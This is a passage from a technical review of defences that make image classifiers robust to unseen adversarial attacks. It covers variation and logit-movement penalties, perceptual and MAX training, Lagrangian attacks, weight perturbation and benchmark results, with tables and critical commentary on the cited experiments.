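Dai and colleagues repeated only the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 experiments, with three random starts. The main effects were much larger than the differences between runs. In this table, ± gives the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training attack | λ | Clean | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0 | 88.29 ± 0.51 | 1.21 ± 0.46 | 0.52 ± 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 84.71 ± 1.32 | 33.70 ± 5.27 | 11.58 ± 0.37 |
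| ℓ∞ | 0 | 83.01 ± 0.29 | 4.17 ± 0.26 | 2.16 ± 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 74.24 ± 2.04 | 19.91 ± 1.12 | 13.35 ± 0.83 |

Clean accuracy varied more between runs with the penalty than without it. The steep drop for WRN-28-10 at λ = 0.7 comes from one run, so it could be partly due to chance. Differences of about a point in union accuracy on CIFAR-100 could also be partly due to chance.

For AT-VR with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, Dai and colleagues tested each network at the epoch where its robust accuracy on the test images was highest. This tends to overstate accuracy, because an epoch can score highest partly by chance. They chose epochs the same way with and without the penalty, so the bias should affect the comparison less than the individual scores. The PAT-VR results don't have this bias because they come from the final epoch.

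None of the experiments used the full ImageNet dataset. The largest images came from ImageNette, which has only ten classes, so the results don't show how the trade-off would look on large images with many classes. The CIFAR-100 results are a reason for doubt, since union accuracy there never exceeded 4%.

### Could the attacks have missed adversarial examples?

Dai and colleagues checked whether the penalty had just hidden the gradients that attacks follow. They reported the accuracy remaining after each of AutoAttack's four parts for the two penalised ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Square Attack, the part that needs no gradients, found no adversarial examples that the other three had missed, which is good evidence that the gains under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes are real.

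But AutoAttack does not cover StAdv, which accounts for the largest gains. A second set of measurements in the same paper suggests that the first StAdv and ReColor searches missed some adversarial examples. Dai and colleagues retested eight of the penalised networks without requiring images to also survive the training attack. Dropping this requirement should have left accuracy the same or raised it, but accuracy under StAdv fell from 18.62% to 16.09% for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and accuracy under ReColor fell from 75.26% to 44.99% for the ℓ2-trained ImageNette network.

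Union accuracy was 0.5 to 2.0 points lower in the second measurement for all eight networks. The large gains on CIFAR-10 remain when these lower figures are used, but on CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ training, the penalised network's union accuracy fell from 3.48% to 2.59%, barely above the 2.42% measured without the penalty. The paper gives no second measurement for the networks without the penalty, whose scores might also have fallen.

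### Tests by other researchers

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust networks, including one trained with AT-VR and one with PAT-VR. The clean accuracies of these two, 72.9% and 72.5%, match those Dai and colleagues reported, so these are probably the networks Dai's group released. If so, Li, Wang and colleagues independently checked the earlier measurements, but did not test whether a new training run would give the same gains.

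The six unseen attacks were a larger ℓ∞ attack, an ℓ2 attack, PPGD, LPA, StAdv and ReColor. The table gives average accuracy under each group of attacks. The first two networks are ResNet-18 and the last two are ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | Other four attacks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 83.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| with VR | 72.9 | 43.3 | 24.8 | 31.0 |
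| PAT | 71.6 | 33.1 | 48.4 | 43.3 |
| PAT with VR | 72.5 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 47.8 |

The penalised ℓ∞ network again did better under attacks that aren't bounded by an ℓp norm, but slightly worse under those that are. It gained 3.1 points overall, but its clean accuracy was 10.5 points lower. Li and colleagues found that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks was almost unrelated to robustness to StAdv and LPA across the networks they tested. The penalty may therefore improve robustness in a way that better ℓ∞ training alone would not.

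The variation penalty improved PAT about half as much in Li and colleagues' tests as in Dai and colleagues' results. Dai and colleagues reported that the penalty raised average accuracy under PPGD, LPA, StAdv and ReColor from 42.1% to 55.0%. Li and colleagues also measured 55.0% with the penalty (PAT-VR), but 48.4% for ordinary PAT. Dai and colleagues seem to have taken their ordinary PAT figures at this budget from the earlier paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, so differences in how these two groups ran the attacks may have inflated the original gain.

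Li and colleagues also applied the ℓ∞ training attack to new kinds of images, such as blurred, noisy or differently collected photographs. The ResNet-18 with VR had slightly higher robust accuracy on these images than ordinary adversarial training, at 31.4% compared with 30.2%. As on the original images, its accuracy without an attack was lower, at 56.4% compared with 64.6%.

Worst-case results look worse on a larger set of attacks. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They divided each network's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that same attack, and took the lowest of the 180 ratios as the worst-case score. This is not an independent check, because the group includes all three people who wrote the original VR paper.

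PAT-VR ranked first with a score of 3.30%, ahead of ordinary PAT with 3.04%. A score of 3.30% means that if the specially trained network had 50% accuracy under the most damaging attack, PAT-VR would have about 1.7%. All 16 networks did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

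## Do penalties on logit movement help when a model is retrained for new attacks?

A defender rarely knows every attack in advance. In the 2025 ICML paper that introduced ALR, Dai and colleagues study a model whose owner trains it against one attack, deploys it, and updates it whenever someone discovers another. Each update should protect against the new attack without losing protection against the old ones. ALR generally helped with this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but not on CIFAR-100.

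They define success by two limits on the loss under the worst of the known attacks. For example, with limits of 2.0 and 1.0 and a grace period of one day, the deployed model's loss may rise to 2.0 when a new attack appears, and the owner then has a day to bring it below 1.0. A penalty could therefore help by making the deployed model less vulnerable to attacks nobody has seen yet, and by making the update less destructive.

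Their procedure, continual robust training, consists of 100 epochs of adversarial training on the initial attack and 10 epochs of fine-tuning for each new one. They compare three ways of choosing attacks during fine-tuning:

- **New attack only.** Every batch uses the latest attack.
- **Worst attack.** The algorithm runs all known attacks on each image and trains on the most damaging result.
- **Sampled attack.** Each batch uses one known attack, and attacks with a higher recent loss come up more often. If two attacks have recent losses of 1 and 3, the algorithm picks them 25% and 75% of the time. This method comes from Croce and Hein.

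### A bound for any two attacks

The case for the penalty rests on a bound on the difference in loss between two attacks:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ K(A₁ + A₂) + D

- L₁ and L₂ are the network's average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger.
- A₁ and A₂ are the greatest distances each attack can move the logits from their clean values, averaged over n sample images. Each is the ALR penalty for that attack.
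- K is the most the loss can change per unit of logit distance, which is √2 for cross-entropy.
- D allows for the limited sample. It equals M√(ln(2/p)/2n), where M is the largest possible loss and p is the chance that the bound fails.

If A₁ is 0.5 and A₂ is 0.8, the first part of the bound is √2 × 1.3 = 1.84. With 10,000 images, a maximum loss of 5 and a 5% chance of failure, D adds only 0.07.

To prove the bound, let a be the image with the highest loss under one attack and b the image with the highest loss under the other. Their losses differ by at most K times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most the distance from a's logits to the original image's logits, plus the distance from the original image's logits to b's. Averaging over the sample and adding D gives the bound.

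The 2022 proof needed both a and b to belong to the larger attack's set. Here each image only has to be compared with the original, so the two sets can overlap without one containing the other, as the ℓ∞ and StAdv sets do. The new bound can also be tighter. In the earlier linear example, where the training attack could move the features by 1 and the unseen attack by 2, it is 1 + 2 = 3, while the variation bound is 4.

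The theorem requires a loss that has an upper limit and changes smoothly. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the 0-or-1 loss jumps, so neither fits well, though capped cross-entropy would. The stated D also looks too small by a factor of two, because the difference between two losses can range from −M to M. Neither problem matters much with 10,000 images.

A more important limitation is that the defender can reduce only A₁ during initial training, because the second attack is not yet known. The bound does not guarantee that reducing A₁ also reduces A₂. During fine-tuning the defender knows both attacks and can reduce both terms, so the theory supports the penalty more directly at that stage. Even then, the bound compares two attacks on the same network, so it does not measure forgetting, which is a change between the network before the update and the network after it. Dai and colleagues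 acknowledge that their theory does not cover this change.

When an ℓ2-trained network was fine-tuned on StAdv, the gap between the loss under the worse of the two attacks and the clean loss was larger when the attacks could move the logits further. Both the gap and the logit movement grew during fine-tuning, but they stayed much lower with a penalty. The clean loss fell with or without a penalty, while the loss under attack fell with one and rose without one, so the smaller gap did not come from making clean performance worse.

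### The four penalties and their cost

Dai and colleagues compare ALR and VR with two penalties that need less computation, uniform regularisation (UR) and Gaussian regularisation (GR). UR and GR add one sample of random noise to the image instead of searching for a damaging image, and penalise the distance between the noisy and clean logits. ALR and VR search for only one step to save time. In fine-tuning, the penalty uses whichever attack the algorithm has selected for that batch.

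If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, the output w·x of a linear classifier changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. With the paper's σ of 0.2, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 11, or 22 times the ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5. Yet it typically changes the output less than half as much as the attack can, because nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the output. Like weight decay, the noise penalty doesn't depend on the attack, so it cannot specifically target the changes that a particular attacker would choose.

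The amount of training time ALR adds is unclear. For what appear to be the same two ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, training time rises from 8.68 to 17.17 hours in one table and from 8.35 to 11.15 hours in another. ALR added 26% to 57% to training time in the other initial training runs, and 26% to 45% to sampled fine-tuning in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. Noise penalties avoid the search that ALR requires, but the comparison of all four penalties lists no training times.

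### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment trains a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and introduces the attacks in the order ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor. The table compares sampled fine-tuning with and without ALR. The penalised network used ALR in both initial training and fine-tuning. Figures are percentages of test images.

| After training on | Clean | Union, known attacks | Union, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
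| ℓ2 | 91.17 → 89.43 | 69.70 → 69.84 | 1.24 → 31.27 |
| StAdv | 84.70 → 86.03 | 48.13 → 55.83 | 13.80 → 15.29 |
| ℓ∞ | 85.05 → 86.57 | 28.96 → 35.68 | 28.63 → 35.52 |
| ReColor | 86.64 → 87.62 | 29.44 → 34.92 | 29.44 → 34.92 |

ALR lowered clean accuracy in initial training, but the penalised network lost less clean accuracy during the updates. It finished with one point more clean accuracy and 5.48 points more union accuracy.

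The penalty also helped before the first update. When StAdv was introduced, accuracy under it was 2.08% for the network without ALR and 48.23% for the network with it. After training only on ℓ2 attacks, the penalised network had higher union accuracy over all four attacks (31.27%) than the unpenalised network had after all three updates (29.44%).

The penalised network's next update, fine-tuning on StAdv, then lowered its accuracy against the still-unknown ℓ∞ attack from 34.00% to 15.36%, which halved its union accuracy over all four attacks. An update can therefore undo much of the protection that a penalty gave against future attacks.

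Fine-tuning on the new attack only is a harder test of forgetting. Updating for StAdv lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 24.3 points without ALR and 7.6 with it. Updating for ℓ∞ lowered StAdv accuracy by 43.3 points without ALR and 14.2 with it. But updating for ReColor lowered ℓ2 accuracy more with ALR (7.6 points) than without it (4.1). The network trained with ALR finished with 19.20% union accuracy, well below the 29.44% that sampled fine-tuning reached without ALR, so continuing to train on old attacks protected the network better than ALR alone.

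The tests of StAdv and ReColor probably overstate robustness. Both attacks ran for only 20 steps, and the 2022 experiments had shown that a short ReColor search can miss many adversarial examples. The 2025 tables are also inconsistent. One ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with ALR seems to appear twice, with the same clean accuracy of 83.18%, but its StAdv accuracy is 34.78% in one place and 19.50% in the other. Two penalised ImageNette networks show similar gaps of 12 points. The higher StAdv figures all come from the sequence experiments, so the union accuracies there may also be too high.

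### Other datasets and another order

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and also with the attacks in the order ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2. In the table below, cells with an arrow show the final result of sampled fine-tuning without ALR, then with it. The last column shows union accuracy for worst-attack fine-tuning without a penalty, after 10 epochs per update.

| Dataset, first attack | Clean, 10 epochs | Union, 10 epochs | Union, 25 epochs | Worst attack, no penalty |
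|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 86.64 → 87.62 | 29.44 → 34.92 | 31.21 → 36.83 | 36.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 85.11 → 84.56 | 37.23 → 38.24 | 36.77 → 39.97 | 41.48 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 84.87 → 85.30 | 36.31 → 42.62 | 40.69 → 44.56 | 41.40 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 84.33 → 83.03 | 50.55 → 51.95 | 50.96 → 52.23 | 54.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 64.82 → 64.11 | 10.57 → 8.11 | 8.40 → 7.35 | 14.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 62.44 → 57.56 | 15.83 → 15.96 | 16.08 → 13.87 | 18.61 |

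The headline gain of 5.48 points is near the top of the range. With ten epochs per update, ALR added more than that on ImageNette when ℓ2 came first, but only 1.0 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette when ℓ∞ came first. An ℓ∞-trained network already resists the later attacks better, so ALR had less room to improve it.

On CIFAR-100, ALR lowered union accuracy in three of four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth, while clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points. In the sequence that began with ℓ2, ALR helped after the first two updates. After the ReColor update, however, the penalised network had 10.89% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 19.78% without the penalty. It was still more accurate than the unpenalised network under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Dai's group suggests that resisting several attacks at once is too hard on this dataset.

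Worst-attack fine-tuning without a penalty reached higher union accuracy than sampled fine-tuning with ALR in five of the six ten-epoch comparisons. Its last update took 2.3 to 2.6 times as long, because it runs every known attack on every image. ALR is therefore mainly a way to recover some of the lost robustness when worst-attack fine-tuning would take too long. The sequence experiments don't include worst-attack fine-tuning with ALR, so they don't show whether combining the two would give more robustness than either alone.

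In the first CIFAR-10 sequence, applying ALR to the features before the final layer, with λ = 5, gave a final union accuracy of 37.15%. This was 2.2 points higher than with the logit penalty, but clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

### Penalties in initial training only

To separate the stages, Dai and colleagues first trained networks on one attack and tested them without fine-tuning. The twelve test attacks were ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor and eight from the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues, which include simulated snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. These are the CIFAR-10 results.

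| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | none | 91.08 | 70.02 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | VR, λ = 0.2 | 89.99 | 70.38 | 48.94 | 5.40 |
| ℓ2 | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| ℓ2 | UR, λ = 5 | 88.34 | 66.66 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| ℓ2 | GR, λ = 0.5 | 86.89 | 68.19 | 49.33 | 4.18 |
| ℓ∞ | none | 85.53 | 50.98 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
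| ℓ∞ | VR, λ = 0.2 | 82.58 | 51.53 | 50.50 | 5.08 |
| ℓ∞ | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 83.18 | 51.47 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
| ℓ∞ | UR, λ = 5 | 78.04 | 40.59 | 51.63 | 8.36 |
| ℓ∞ | GR, λ = 0.5 | 80.65 | 46.12 | 52.06 | 6.28 |

Random noise did about as well as the adversarial penalties on average, but it lowered clean accuracy more and also lowered accuracy on the training attack. UR gave the ℓ∞-trained network its best union accuracy but lowered its accuracy on the training attack by 10.4 points. Much of the union gain came from StAdv, where accuracy rose from 6.34% to 42.25%. Even the best network failed on more than 91% of images when the attacker could choose among all twelve attacks.

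All four penalties lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under Glitch, one of the eight additional attacks. Most of that loss came from lower clean accuracy. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, the network still classified 89% correctly under Glitch without a penalty, 88% with ALR and 86% with UR.

The results were less orderly when the training attack was not an ℓp attack. After training on Snow, VR at λ = 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 6 points and average robust accuracy by 3.3 compared with the unpenalised network. At λ = 0.2, it lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points and raised average robust accuracy by 12. After training on the elastic attack, accuracy under StAdv was 7.5% without ALR, and 51.4%, 17.6% and 40.1% with ALR at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. These jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effect of the penalty.

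### Why noise fails in fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues then reversed the experiment by adding the penalty only during fine-tuning. They used ImageNette and 144 pairs of initial and new attacks, including pairs in which the new attack was a larger version of the initial one. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs. They highlight a gain of 7.85 points for a network that moved from ℓ2 to Snow, but also report a gain of 8.66 points for a move from StAdv to Kaleidoscope. Clean accuracy generally fell. Although ALR is meant to prevent forgetting, it also tended to lower accuracy on the initial attack when the new one was ℓ∞.

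UR and GR usually lowered union accuracy when the defender used them in fine-tuning. The choice of test may be part of the reason. After initial training, eleven of the twelve test attacks are unseen, so a penalty can lower accuracy on the training attack and still raise union accuracy. After fine-tuning, the union covers only two attacks, both used in training, so a penalty that lowers accuracy on known attacks but raises it on unseen ones will look harmful.

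That trade-off can be very unfavourable for attacks unlike noise. After initial training on the elastic attack, UR at λ = 2 lowered accuracy under that attack from 79.5% to 51.3%, and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 67.8%. A warp that changes the logits a lot can be almost impossible to find at random. Penalising logit changes under random noise may therefore limit the network's flexibility without making its logits more stable under the warp, whereas ALR searches for the warp itself.

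Research on incremental learning suggests why fine-tuning needs a penalty like this. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) studied robust networks that learn in stages. They found that each new stage destroys the flat loss around images that robust networks typically have, and they designed a method to preserve it. ALR may do something similar by keeping the logits steady during an update, though the networks in their study were not learning to resist new kinds of attack.

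When Dai and colleagues used a penalty only in initial training and then fine-tuned without it, all four penalties usually raised the final union accuracy. ALR and VR did so more consistently than noise. But for six initial attacks, including StAdv and ReColor, UR could leave clean accuracy higher after fine-tuning than no penalty did. A defender could therefore use noise first and ALR later, though these experiments don't test that combination.

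### ALR or VR?

Because VR can be up to twice as large as ALR, it may need only half the λ to have the same effect. The CIFAR-10 results from initial training fit this quite well. Each cell gives VR first, then ALR at twice the λ.

| Training attack | λ | Clean | StAdv | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.05, 0.1 | 90.15, 90.40 | 1.88, 2.27 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 89.24, 89.49 | 4.27, 4.29 | 1.92, 1.78 |
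| ℓ∞ | 0.05, 0.1 | 84.57, 85.06 | 7.82, 7.43 | 1.92, 1.95 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1, 0.2 | 84.98, 85.23 | 11.45, 8.96 | 3.45, 2.44 |

The two penalties performed almost equally well here. VR did better in the last row, and ALR had slightly higher clean accuracy throughout, but neither difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

For other training attacks, the choice of penalty sometimes mattered more. At the highest strengths tested (0.5 for ALR and 0.2 for VR), ALR had the higher average robust accuracy for six of the twelve training attacks, and VR for the other six. After training on Kaleidoscope, ALR raised the average from 21.5% to 36.3%, while VR lowered it to 20.7%. After training on Snow, VR reached 32.8% and ALR 24.1%. Some of these results are erratic, so they don't establish which penalty suits which attack.

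The clearest reason to prefer ALR over VR is that ALR's gains in fine-tuning were much more consistent. ALR is also simpler to compute because it has to find only one altered image instead of two.

### When the defender has only a few examples

ALR needs an algorithm that can search for new altered images. The experiments assume that the defender has one as soon as an attack becomes known, as would happen if researchers published the algorithm. A company that discovers an attack on its own system might have only a few of the altered images. It would then have to reconstruct the attack before using ALR, or fall back on a penalty such as UR or GR, which needs no attack but did harm in fine-tuning. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by training on a small number of adversarial examples at each stage, with a framework that includes a margin-based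 loss.

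## How do the penalties compare with other ways of widening robustness?

A variation penalty keeps the same training attack but changes what the network learns from it. A defender could instead train on several attacks at once, choose a broader attack, or penalise something other than how much the logits move.

### Training on every listed attack

Dai and colleagues (2022) compared VR with MAX training, a method from Tramèr and Boneh. Like worst-attack fine-tuning, MAX training runs every attack on a list against each training image and trains on the most damaging result. The method suits union accuracy, which also depends on the most damaging attack.

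Each cell below gives the result for MAX training first, then for adversarial training with VR, as percentages of test images. The union covers ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv and ReColor. To count as robust to the union, an image does not also have to survive the training attack.

| Dataset, network | Training attack with VR | Clean | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 77.81, 85.21 | 38.90, 32.15 | 27.23, 11.27 |
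| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 77.81, 72.91 | 38.90, 16.09 | 27.23, 10.58 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 80.98, 72.73 | 9.83, 23.15 | 4.98, 13.26 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 67.26, 77.80 | 42.98, 11.96 | 26.12, 5.38 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 69.32, 85.22 | 57.04, 16.25 | 37.25, 5.83 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 69.32, 78.01 | 57.04, 51.75 | 37.25, 31.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 52.06, 51.53 | 8.01, 4.17 | 5.04, 2.26 |
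| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 52.06, 48.97 | 8.01, 4.70 | 5.04, 2.59 |

MAX training reached higher union accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, but it trained on the same four attacks used in the test. Each penalised network trained on a single ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attack, with a smaller budget than in the test. Dai and colleagues therefore treat MAX training as an upper bound on what VR could achieve. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on the test attacks added about 16 points of union accuracy.

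MAX training can give higher or lower clean accuracy than VR, depending on which VR network it is compared with. On CIFAR-10, the MAX-trained ResNet-18 had 7.4 points less clean accuracy than the ℓ2 network with VR, but 4.9 points more than the ℓ∞ network with VR. Among the seven comparisons where MAX training had higher union accuracy, VR came proportionally closest on ImageNette with ℓ∞ attacks, reaching 83% of MAX training's figure. Its clean accuracy there was 8.7 points higher than MAX training's.

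The wide network is the exception, perhaps because the two methods were trained and tested differently. Dai and colleagues trained with MAX for 100 epochs and tested the final network, but they trained with VR for 200 epochs and tested the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. They suggest that 100 epochs may have been too few for the wide network under MAX training. Its accuracy under StAdv was only 9.83%, although StAdv was one of its training attacks.

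Robust overfitting could also explain the result, since testing the final epoch doesn't guard against it. Robust accuracy on the training images would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it should be low if the network needed more training and high if it had overfitted. In either case, the architecture can learn to resist several attacks. Dai's group fine-tuned the same kind of network on the worst of four attacks in 2025 and reached 36% union accuracy, though with smaller ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The 4.98% is therefore poor evidence that a penalty is better than MAX training for wide networks.

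MAX training also takes more computation as the list of attacks grows. With four ten-step attacks, it processes 40 altered images for each training image, compared with 30 for ten-step VR. It also requires a working algorithm for every attack on the list. The comparison with VR doesn't show how well MAX training protects against attacks not on the list.

### Perceptual training and the Lagrangian attack

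Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a single attack whose LPIPS budget allows many kinds of change. During training, a fast version of the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) searches for ten steps. The steps get smaller while the penalty for exceeding the budget grows, so the search can go well over the budget at first and then move back towards it.

Training on a perceptual attack seems to matter more than adding VR to training on an ℓ∞ attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, PAT without a penalty had much higher average accuracy under attack than the ℓ∞-trained network with VR, and similar clean accuracy. But PAT used a larger network, and two of the six test attacks were perceptual attacks like the one used in its training.

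Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that PAT works well mainly because it subtracts a penalty from the attack's objective, not because it uses LPIPS. They replaced LPIPS with ordinary ℓ2 distance and removed the fixed budget. Their attack looks for the change δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂

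Here λ is a constant in the attack, not the strength of a penalty on the network. The attack enlarges its change to an image as long as each extra unit of ℓ2 distance adds more than λ to the loss. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a change of size r can raise the loss on one image by 2r − r². The slope, 2 − 2r, falls to 0.5 at r = 0.75, so the attack stops there. If a change of size r can raise the loss on another image by only 0.6r − r², the attack stops at r = 0.05.

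The size of the change therefore varies from image to image. Azizmalayeri and Rohban found that the attack made large changes to images that the network confidently classified correctly, and almost none to images that it confidently misclassified. The search takes five steps, which get smaller as the penalty on distance gets stronger. It needs about half the time of a ten-step PGD attack, whereas VR can triple training time.

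The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To make the comparison fair, the training budgets were adjusted so that most networks had clean accuracy close to 80%. The last column averages seven tests: the four shown before it, random noise, blur, and an attack that changes ten pixels.

| Training | Clean | ReColor | StAdv | Elastic | JPEG | Average of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 79.98 | 58.94 | 16.17 | 34.28 | 38.57 | 40.84 |
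| ℓ2 | 78.59 | 53.57 | 19.73 | 26.67 | 60.14 | 47.72 |
| MSD | 80.62 | 55.34 | 14.86 | 33.88 | 53.86 | 46.91 |
| PAT | 80.31 | 66.45 | 45.31 | 34.02 | 48.16 | 49.44 |
| Lagrangian attack | 80.43 | 69.14 | 41.57 | 36.83 | 61.37 | 55.37 |

The Lagrangian attack gave the best average, 5.9 points above PAT, though PAT did better under StAdv. The average includes random noise and blur, which are not optimized to cause errors. Without them, its lead over PAT falls to 4.2 points. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average lead was 3.2 points, or 1.6 without noise and blur.

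Maini and colleagues designed multi steepest descent (MSD), a relative of MAX training, for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. At each PGD step, MSD tries an update for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It did no better on average than training on ℓ2 attacks alone, and worse under StAdv. Training on more attacks may therefore help little against other attacks if the training attacks are all similar.

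Azizmalayeri and Rohban also tested whether variable budgets explain their attack's success. They trained with ordinary PGD but reduced its budget in stages, to as little as 3%, for images where the network gave the correct class a low probability. This raised the average over the seven tests by 3.7 points for ℓ∞ training but only 0.8 for ℓ2 training. The Lagrangian network's lead over ordinary ℓ2 training was 7.7 points, so this simple version of a variable budget reproduces little of that lead.

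The theory concerns the slope of the loss at the point where the attack stops. One more unit of ℓ2 distance there would add about λ to the loss, so an unseen attack that makes a slightly larger ℓ2 change should add only a little more loss. The argument is weaker for StAdv and ReColor, whose changes can be large in ℓ2 distance but hardly noticeable to a person.

The measured slopes only partly support the theory. The Lagrangian network had the lowest average slope, 0.38, but the ℓ∞ network had the next lowest, 0.63, and did worst in the table on unseen attacks. PAT had a steeper slope, 0.76, and did much better on them. As with variation, a network can also lower this slope by shrinking its logits.

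Azizmalayeri and Rohban's paper predates VR, but its ℓ2 network, trained with a budget of 1.3, provides a rough check on whether VR merely imitates a larger training budget. That network had 78.59% clean accuracy and 19.73% accuracy under StAdv. The ResNet-18 that Dai and colleagues trained with VR and a budget of 0.5 had 85.21% clean accuracy and 32.15% under StAdv. If the two groups' StAdv tests were about equally strong, VR protected better against StAdv than the larger budget did, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. The larger budget probably gave more protection against ℓ2 changes of size 1, with 51.5% accuracy compared with 40.8%, though Azizmalayeri and Rohban used a weaker test for this attack.

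### Penalising activation patterns

Jin and Rinard's manifold regularisation does not use adversarial training. Dai and colleagues describe it in *MultiRobustBench*, their 2023 comparison of defences. Training adds random changes to each image and penalises the network when different units are active for different versions of the same image. A second penalty reduces the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

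In a ReLU network, two images with the same activation pattern pass through the same linear function. The first of the two penalties therefore encourages the network to behave linearly near each image, and the second limits how steep that function can be. Together they should limit how far the logits move, as VR does, but without searching for damaging changes.

Jin and Rinard's network had some robustness to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and LPIPS attacks, although it was not trained on any of them. It ranked third of 16 for worst-case robustness in *MultiRobustBench*, ahead of many adversarially trained networks. Its clean accuracy was 72.14%, close to that of PAT.

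### Penalising sensitivity to weight changes

Weight decay penalises large weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) instead penalises weights at which a small change would greatly increase the loss. Its method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network as follows:

1. Attack each image in the batch as usual.
2. Find a small change v to the weights that raises the average loss on the attacked images as far as possible. In each layer, the norm of v may be at most a fraction γ of the norm of the weights.
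3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights, w + v.
4. Use this gradient to update the original weights w.

Suppose a network could use a weight of 1, with a loss of 0.50, or a weight of 2, with a loss of 0.52. A 1% change to the weight can raise the first loss to 0.60 and the second to 0.53. AWP minimizes the raised loss, so it leads to the weight of 2. Weight decay leads to the weight of 1, because both the weight and the original loss are smaller.

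AWP limits v relative to the size of each layer's weights, so a network can't satisfy it just by making one layer's weights smaller and the next layer's larger. That rescaling can lower a weight penalty without changing the outputs.

AWP reduced robust overfitting in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks. At the end of training, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.73% with AWP and 44.44% without it. At each network's best epoch, accuracy was 55.39% with AWP and 52.79% without it. Adding an ℓ1 or ℓ2 weight penalty did not beat ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. AWP's gain was in addition to any from weight decay, which the networks already used at a common setting of 5×10⁻⁴.

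On a wide residual network, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. Clean accuracy fell by half a point with ordinary adversarial training and rose by 0.7 points with TRADES. AWP added only about 8% to training time. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect, so AWP needed to search for damaging ones.

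These gains were measured under the threat model used in training. The theory behind AWP also concerns the gap in performance between training and test images, not between different attacks. The AWP results therefore don't establish protection against unseen attacks, and neither do the weight-decay results of Pang and colleagues.

### Benchmarks of many attacks

In an early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet classifiers against a wide range of attacks, including four new ones. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that testing only against ℓ∞ attacks gave too narrow a picture. These results date from 2019, three years before variation regularisation (VR), so they don't show where VR would rank.

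*MultiRobustBench* includes VR in combination with PAT (PAT-VR). For each attack, Dai and colleagues divided a network's accuracy by that of a network trained on that attack. The worst-case score is the lowest of these ratios, and the average score is their mean. The table shows the top three networks on each score.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average score, rank | Worst-case score, rank |
|---|---|---|---|
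| Madaan and colleagues, extra images | 88.87 | 67.76, 1st | at most 2.47 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, ℓ2 attacks | 91.79 | 65.44, 2nd | at most 2.47 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 81.45 | 63.54, 3rd | at most 2.47 |
| PAT-VR | 72.47 | at most 63.54, 4th or 5th | 3.30, 1st |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.14 | at most 63.54, 4th or 5th | 2.47, 3rd |
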